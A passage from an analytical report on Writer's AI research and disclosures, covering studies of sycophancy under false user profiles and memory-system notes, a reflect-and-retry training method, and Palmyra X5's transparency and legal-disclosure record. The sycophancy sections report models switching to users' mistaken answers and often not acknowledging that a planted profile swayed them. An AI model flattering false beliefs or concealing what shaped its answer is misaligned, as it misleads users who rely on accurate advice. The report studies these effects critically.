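The false profile usually lowered scores the most. GPT-5.2 scored 87% on FinanceBench without interference, 91% after a rebuttal, 87% after a contradiction and 49% with a false profile in the prompt. But on Finance Agent, the profile in the prompt left Claude Opus 4.5's score almost unchanged. The effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is unclear because two tables give different FinanceBench scores for the same condition, 62% and 45%.

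Gemini 3 Pro fell furthest on FinanceBench, from 83% to 24%. Writer's *Personalized AI might be taking your side over the truth* (2026), a post for general readers, reports drops "as high as 71%" when developers add memory and personalization. The 71% figure is Gemini's relative drop, which equals 59 percentage points. Gemini still scored 83% with a neutral profile, so personalization alone did not cause the drop.

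To generate the false profiles, Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the correct answer and instructed it to steer the assistant away from that answer. Some profiles contain much more than a mistaken opinion. One describes an analyst who has reported AI assistants for giving growth figures in the correct range, and who can approve or reject AI tools for the whole team. In another, the user's team has its own simplified formula for how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. A model that follows the formula gets the question wrong, although many employers would want it to do so. The results show how models respond to targeted pressure but do not measure how often ordinary user profiles cause errors.

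The researchers also measured the share of wrong answers that did not acknowledge the profile's influence. On Finance Agent, with the profile in a tool result, this share ranged from 42% for GLM-4.7 to 100% for both Claude models. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) says that most models exceeded 90%, but only four of the eight did.

Even those figures overstate the profile's hidden influence. Opus 4.5 got 35% of the Finance Agent tasks wrong without a profile and 46% wrong with one, so most of its errors would probably have happened anyway. In those cases there was no influence to disclose.

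Filtering the prompt through another language model raised Gemini from 24% to 61% on FinanceBench. Labelling the profile as unreliable raised Opus 4.5 from 55% to 83% but did not help GPT-5-Nano. To apply that label in practice, a real system would first have to know which notes were unreliable.

### What memory systems leave out

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal and colleagues tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, with a benchmark they call MIST. These systems automatically extract short statements from a user's past conversations and supply them to the model in later ones.

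They built MIST from 598 existing questions on science, medicine and moral choices. For each question, a language model invented a plausible mistake for a user to believe. Two models then acted out a conversation in which the user defended the mistake and an assistant politely corrected it. Finally, the model under test answered the original question, given either the full conversation or the memory system's notes. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model switched to the user's mistaken answer, counting only those it had answered correctly without the conversation or the notes.

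| Sycophancy rate on moral questions (%) | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 34.6 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 | 40.2 | 22.3 | 15.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4 | 55.3 | 47.9 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2 | 69.8 | 61.1 | 31.8 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1 | 46.7 | 30.6 | 17.3 |

In its summary, Writer highlights the 25-fold rise for Sonnet 4.6 with Mem0. This is the largest ratio in the study, in large part because Sonnet's starting rate was very low. The other models' rates rose four- to ninefold with Mem0, and Sonnet still ended up slightly less sycophantic than any of them. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.5% to 4.3% with Mem0 and MiniMax became slightly less sycophantic with MemOS. GPT-5.2 showed no meaningful effect on mathematics.

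Bensal and colleagues trace the problem to extraction, which tends to keep what the user claimed and drop the correction. In one conversation, a mother argued that she could put off changing her baby's nappy if the baby was not upset, but conceded that changing it promptly matters for skin health. Mem0 recorded her view that waiting was fine and left out the concession. The model then changed its correct answer to the wrong one.

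The researchers tested this explanation by varying the conversations. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had agreed with the user and 42.1% when it had firmly disagreed, so Mem0's notes seem to have included almost none of the disagreement. With Zep, which also records some of what the assistant says, disagreement cut the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

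Presentation also matters, although in its summary Writer blames the content of the notes "as opposed to the format". Presenting the notes as a conversation reduced the average rate on moral questions from 31.2% to 20.0%. Replacing the notes with the full conversation but keeping the original prompt reduced it to 21.4%.

Some of the moral questions are also open to dispute. In one, a bully demands lunch money, and standing up to him is scored as correct and running away as a mistake. The question asks what "the user" should do, so a model could reasonably treat a note about the user's values as relevant. The conversations are also synthetic. The share that at least one of four human raters found very realistic was 82% for the moral conversations and 38% for the science ones, compared with 96% for a sample of real chats.

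Bensal and colleagues tested two main remedies, both on Mem0 with GPT-5.2. The simpler one relabels the assistant's messages as the user's, so that Mem0 extracts them too. This cut the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 20.3%. The other replaces the notes with a prose summary of about the same length that covers both sides of the conversation, which cut the rate to 12.8%. Neither reduced accuracy on a separate test of factual recall. A written warning that the notes might contain mistakes cut the rate only to 26.5%.

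Neither main remedy is ready for use. Relabelling makes Mem0 record the mistake and its correction as conflicting beliefs of the same user, and Bensal and colleagues describe it as a probe that is unsuitable for deployment. Writer is more optimistic in its summary of the research, saying that relabelling "works cleanly" with existing memory systems. The summaries used in the other remedy cannot reconcile old information with new, so the researchers expect them to get worse as a user's history grows.

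### Other evidence on memory and sycophancy

Bensal and colleagues' claim to have done the first systematic evaluation of the effect is true only in a narrow sense. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had already linked stored user profiles to greater agreement, with exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout, and *OP-Bench* (2026) had included sycophancy in its tests of agents with memory. Writer's contribution was to compare commercial memory systems with the full conversations they drew on.

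The broadest independent check is PRISK, a test of 13 models by researchers at the University of Illinois and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each model a user profile, retrieved past conversations, both or neither, and scored its resistance to sycophancy from 0 to 100. Sonnet 4.6 scored 49 with no personal information, 52 with retrieved conversations and 1 with a profile. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of responses also reversed.

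Profiles did more harm than conversations for most models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the idea that a bare statement of what the user thinks is riskier than the discussion it came from. The support is indirect, because Wang and colleagues did not test Mem0, MemOS or Zep, and they deliberately kept the conversations free of anything that would answer the question. Asking a model to consider whether it needed the personal information helped only partly. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had both a profile and conversations, this raised its score from 15 to 34, still far below the nearly 100 it scored with neither.

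None of these sycophancy studies reports a result for Palmyra, although Writer included Palmyra in FailSafeQA. Writer says the sycophancy findings inform how it trains its own models.

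## How Palmyra is trained and what Writer discloses

Writer has published one training method in enough detail for others to repeat it, and it has answered a long questionnaire about how it built Palmyra X5. It has not said that it used the method on X5 or any other Palmyra product.

### Learning from failed attempts

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a model to explain its own mistakes. The method requires tasks that a program can mark right or wrong.

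1. The model attempts a task. If it succeeds, nothing more happens.
2. If it fails, a prompt tells it so and asks for a short explanation of what went wrong, called a reflection.
3. The model tries again with the reflection in view.
4. If the second attempt succeeds, the training algorithm rewards the reflection but not the answer.

The last step is meant to teach the model to reflect well in general, not to specialise in one task. The algorithm is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It has the model write several reflections on the same failure and compares the results. In its standard form, a reflection with reward $r_i$ gets a weight, called its advantage, of

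$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight reflections lead to a correct answer, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two successful reflections get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training then makes text like the successful reflections more likely and text like the others less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so it must already have some ability at the task. Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, never learned to correct itself on one of the two tasks.

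That task was function calling, in which the model must choose the right software tool and fill in its settings exactly. The other was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. In one example, the model must make 76 from the numbers 4, 73, 4 and 23, and a correct answer is (4 × 23 − 73) × 4. Bensal and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 12,000 function calls and 15,000 puzzles.

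| Accuracy (%) | Untrained, first try | Untrained, second try | Trained, first try | Trained, second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling: Qwen-2-7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Function calling: Qwen-2-72B | 73.7 | 76.6 | – | – |
| Countdown: Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Countdown: Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |
| Countdown: Qwen-2.5-72B | 45.2 | 49.9 | – | – |
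| Countdown: Palmyra 1.7B | 26.8 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 38.6 |

Training raised second-try scores by an average of 9 percentage points on function calling and 16 on Countdown. The paper also says that small trained models outperform untrained ones ten times larger. In the table, the trained 7-billion-parameter models lead the untrained 72-billion ones by 0.7 and 0.4 points, which is close enough to call a tie.

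It is less clear that the models learned to reflect in general. Most of the gain appears on the first try, before the model has written any reflection. Bensal and colleagues suggest that training improved reasoning as a whole. But after Countdown training, no model gained more than 0.8 points on two other mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, and several lost a little. The paper presents these steady scores as evidence that the models forgot nothing, but the scores also count against a general improvement in reasoning.

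A simpler explanation is that the models learned the tasks. The Countdown prompt included the rule that each number could appear only once, but not the rule that the model had to use all of them. For example, (23 − 4) × 4 makes 76 but fails because it leaves out 73. A model could improve a good deal just by learning to use every number. The results tables don't include two comparisons that would help settle the question: a second try without a reflection, and ordinary training that rewards correct answers directly.

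Bensal and colleagues left open whether the skill carries over from one task to another. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) addresses this more directly by training a model to turn one batch of attempts into instructions for future tasks, though the reward still comes from replaying the old batch. The *R$^3$L* method (2026) also has a model reflect and retry. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the retry beat the original attempt 73.9% of the time on the simulated chores of ALFWorld but only 36.5% of the time on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Reflection seems to help much more with some kinds of error than with others.

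The only Palmyra model that Bensal and colleagues trained was the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Palmyra X4 appears in their results only as an untrained comparison.

In November 2024, Writer announced "self-evolving models", meaning models that keep learning after release. Its research page lists the announcement with a title and a date. According to the X5 launch release, Amazon (2025), the Palmyra family includes self-evolving models, but neither page names one or gives a test result. X5 does not fit the description, because Writer describes no training stage that continues after release and says that the model retains no user data.

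### Writer's account of Palmyra X5

That account comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score AI developers on 100 yes-or-no items. Writer filled in a form for the December 2025 edition, and Stanford CRFM published the answers.

X5 has 456 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the parameters, here about 50 billion, work on any one token. Writer trained it in three stages:

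- **Pretraining:** the model learned from 4 trillion tokens of text, first from a broad collection and then from material in particular fields. The text was 82% English.
- **Fine-tuning:** it then trained on 80 billion tokens aimed at business uses such as finance, healthcare and law.
- **Preference optimization:** finally, it learned from 20 million pairs of responses, each with one marked as better.

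The training data also included 200 million images with text and 15 million scanned documents. Some of the text was synthetic, written by an internal model that Writer does not name. Writer lists a team of 22 people, eight of them AI researchers.

Writer estimates that the final training run took $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, using the common rule of thumb that each active parameter needs about six operations per training token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model. The run took about four weeks and 340,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU chip running for an hour). Writer puts the total cost at $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development.

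### Do the figures fit together?

Several of these figures agree with each other, but the computing speed they imply is hard to believe.

| Figures compared | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, tokens and FLOPs | 6 × 50 billion × 4 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Fits |
| GPUs, weeks and GPU-hours | 512 × 4 weeks = 344,000 hours | Fits |
| FLOPs and GPU-hours | 1.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (340,000 × 3,600 seconds) = 980 trillion a second per GPU | Does not fit |

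Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training. Large training runs commonly reach less than half the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 can work twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would make the implied speed possible, but Writer does not state the precision it trained in. The older A100 peaks at about 312 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, less than a third of the implied speed, and has no equivalent 8-bit mode for training.

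The type of chip therefore matters, and Writer gives two different answers. One describes clusters of 512 GPUs, "mixed A100/H100", and the next lists 512 H100s. A mixture makes the speed harder to explain. If all the chips were H100s, Writer's energy estimate of 140 megawatt-hours looks low. It assumes 0.4 kilowatts per GPU, including the data centre's overhead, but the most powerful version of the H100 can draw 0.7 kilowatts by itself.

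Writer said in the launch release that it trained X5 for "just $1 million in GPUs", far less than the $6 million for compute. Both figures could be correct if the smaller one covers only the final run. Over 340,000 GPU-hours, $1 million works out to $2.94 an hour, a plausible price for renting an H100 in 2025, while $6 million works out to nearly $18 an hour.

The cost of experiments is harder to explain. Writer says that all the computing behind X5, including trial runs, came to $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, which would make the final run 4% of the total. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, interpret Writer's costs as 80% for the final run and 20% for research computing. On that reading, an operation in an experiment cost about a hundredth as much as one in the final run. If the final run cost $1 million instead, about $6.5 million remains for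 the experiments. Even at the improbable speed above, the experiments would have needed over 8 million GPU-hours, so Writer would have paid about 80 cents an hour.

The index gave Writer a point for each of these answers, including both of the conflicting ones about chips. A point shows that a company provided the requested information, but not that the information is correct.

### What earned 72 points

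Writer scored 72 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), ranking second of the 13 companies. IBM scored 95, AI21 Labs scored 66 and the average was 41. Writer scored 56 in the previous edition, in May 2024. According to the index, only Writer and IBM improved between the two editions, though the scores are only loosely comparable because 55 of the 100 items were new.

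Writer did best on computing resources, where it and IBM earned every point and no other company earned half. Only Writer and IBM disclosed what their models cost to build. Larger rivals usually keep such figures secret, so Writer's answers add to the public record even when they are imperfect.

Writer got at least ten of the 72 points for stating that it lacks something or does not know it. It got a point each for saying that it had no bug bounty, no watermark, no programme giving researchers access and no guide to responsible use. It got another for saying that it did not know the pay or working conditions of people employed by its data suppliers. Some of these answers are useful, since a customer may want to know that there is no bug bounty.

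Writer's score of 100% for usage data is harder to defend, because four of its five answers were "Not disclosed" or "No disclosure to company". A developer can earn a point on the index if it does not have the information and explains who does. Wan and colleagues say that business suppliers such as Writer lack data from the companies that deploy their models. Yet Writer reported elsewhere on the form that its own platform had about 40,000 monthly users and that enterprises made up about 75% of usage.

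The 28 missing points include much of what an outsider would need to judge how X5 came to behave as it does. Writer does not disclose:

- the public datasets it used, or the name of its web crawler and how site owners can opt out
- the companies that licensed data to it, or what it paid them
- how much of the data came from each field
- the results of its risk tests
- the training code or the model's weights (the values of its parameters)

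Writer says it would block a release if more than 3% of test responses were flagged as toxic, but without the results, readers can't tell how close X5 came to that limit. It describes the model's risks in a technical report for customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The only outside group it names as having tested the model before release is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well models use software tools.

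Writer also says in one answer that it uses fine-tuning and human feedback to reduce risks, but when asked how well this works, it answers, "We do not mitigate risk in this way." The index's scorers noticed the contradiction and withheld the point.

### Where the models come from

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its parts. Two companies can use the same architecture and train separate models from scratch. A company can also start from another's weights, as Writer did when it built Palmyra X6 on GLM 5.2.

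In *What is the base model of Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K?* on Hugging Face, ZixuanKe asked Writer to confirm a guess that its financial model was based on Meta's Llama 3. Writer replied that the base was its own Palmyra-X-003, and that although this uses the Llama architecture, "it's not the Llama model". NVIDIA also gives the architecture as Llama but names the base as Palmyra-X-004. The weights can be downloaded, so researchers could compare them with Llama's to test Writer's claim that it trained the base separately.

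Writer disclosed more about its small models. Its *Introducing the Palmyra-mini family* (2025) says that all the base models use Alibaba's Qwen architecture and that one of the three releases began as NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B. Writer trained that model further with reinforcement learning. It reported that the model became more accurate on a single attempt but gave less varied answers, so taking the most common of 64 answers worked less well than before. Writer does not say in the announcement whether the training used reflections.

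Writer told the index that X5 "is not dependent on or derived from any model". Outsiders cannot check this, because the weights are private and Writer has not published a detailed description of the architecture.

### Legal duties to describe training data

Two laws now require AI developers to publish information about training data, and both may apply to Writer.

The first is the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of the content used to train it. Writer (2025) accepts that it is such a provider, lists training summaries among its duties and says it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. In the official template, providers are expected to give some of the information missing from Writer's index answers, such as the names of large public datasets and web crawlers.

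Writer does not appear to have published a summary for X5 or X6. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that collects and grades such summaries, had found 80 but lists both Palmyra models among 46 for which it found none. The same list includes several models from Google, Anthropic and IBM. The researchers warn that summaries are hard to find because companies publish them in different places.

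A missing summary does not prove that Writer has broken the law. The EU began enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026, but models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, including X5, which came out in April 2025. X6 came out after enforcement began, but it is a modified version of another company's model. Under Commission guidelines, the modifier generally counts as a new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute, and the summary then has to cover only the modification.

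The Act presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs carry systemic risk, and it imposes stricter safety duties on them. Writer says all its models fall below this threshold. X5's final run is about an eighth of the threshold, but the total with experiments is three times it, so Writer's conclusion holds only if the experiments do not count.

The second law is California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about the datasets they used (Goodwin, 2025). The law may exclude enterprise models that are not generally available to the public, according to National Law Review. It is unclear whether Writer could rely on this exclusion, since it told the index that about a quarter of X5's usage came from consumers. The law also covers companies that substantially modify a model, according to Conventus Law, so building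 on GLM 5.2 would not alone exempt X6. Writer does not appear to have published an AB 2013 disclosure, and its page on global AI regulation, last updated in August 2025, does not mention the law.

### How much should Writer disclose?

Writer told the index that it doesn't give outsiders access to its training data because its models are proprietary and for reasons of confidentiality and security. Wan and colleagues write that copyright lawsuits discourage AI companies in general from naming their data, and that investment in computing gives them a reason to hide how they use their computing resources. Conventus Law says that AB 2013 has no trade secret protections. A company could reasonably worry that a full list of sources would help competitors copy its data collection.

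But copyright holders cannot easily enforce their rights if they do not know whose work a company used. AB 2013's main sponsor, quoted in Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*, wanted consumers to be able to judge whether they trust a system. Researchers need to know a model's training data to interpret its test scores, because the data may have included the test questions. Writer says it checked X5 for this overlap but did not publish the amount, and neither did any other company in the index.

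Writer's reasons justify withholding some things better than others. Medical and legal records may contain private information, and publishing the weights would give away the product. But the name of a crawler reveals little to a competitor, and site owners need it to block the crawler. Risk results could also be useful to people who have no contract with Writer, such as a patient whose records a hospital summarises with Palmyra. IBM sells to the same kind of customer and earned all 34 of the index's points for data, computing and other resources that go into a model, which suggests that a business supplier can disclose much more than Writer does and still compete.
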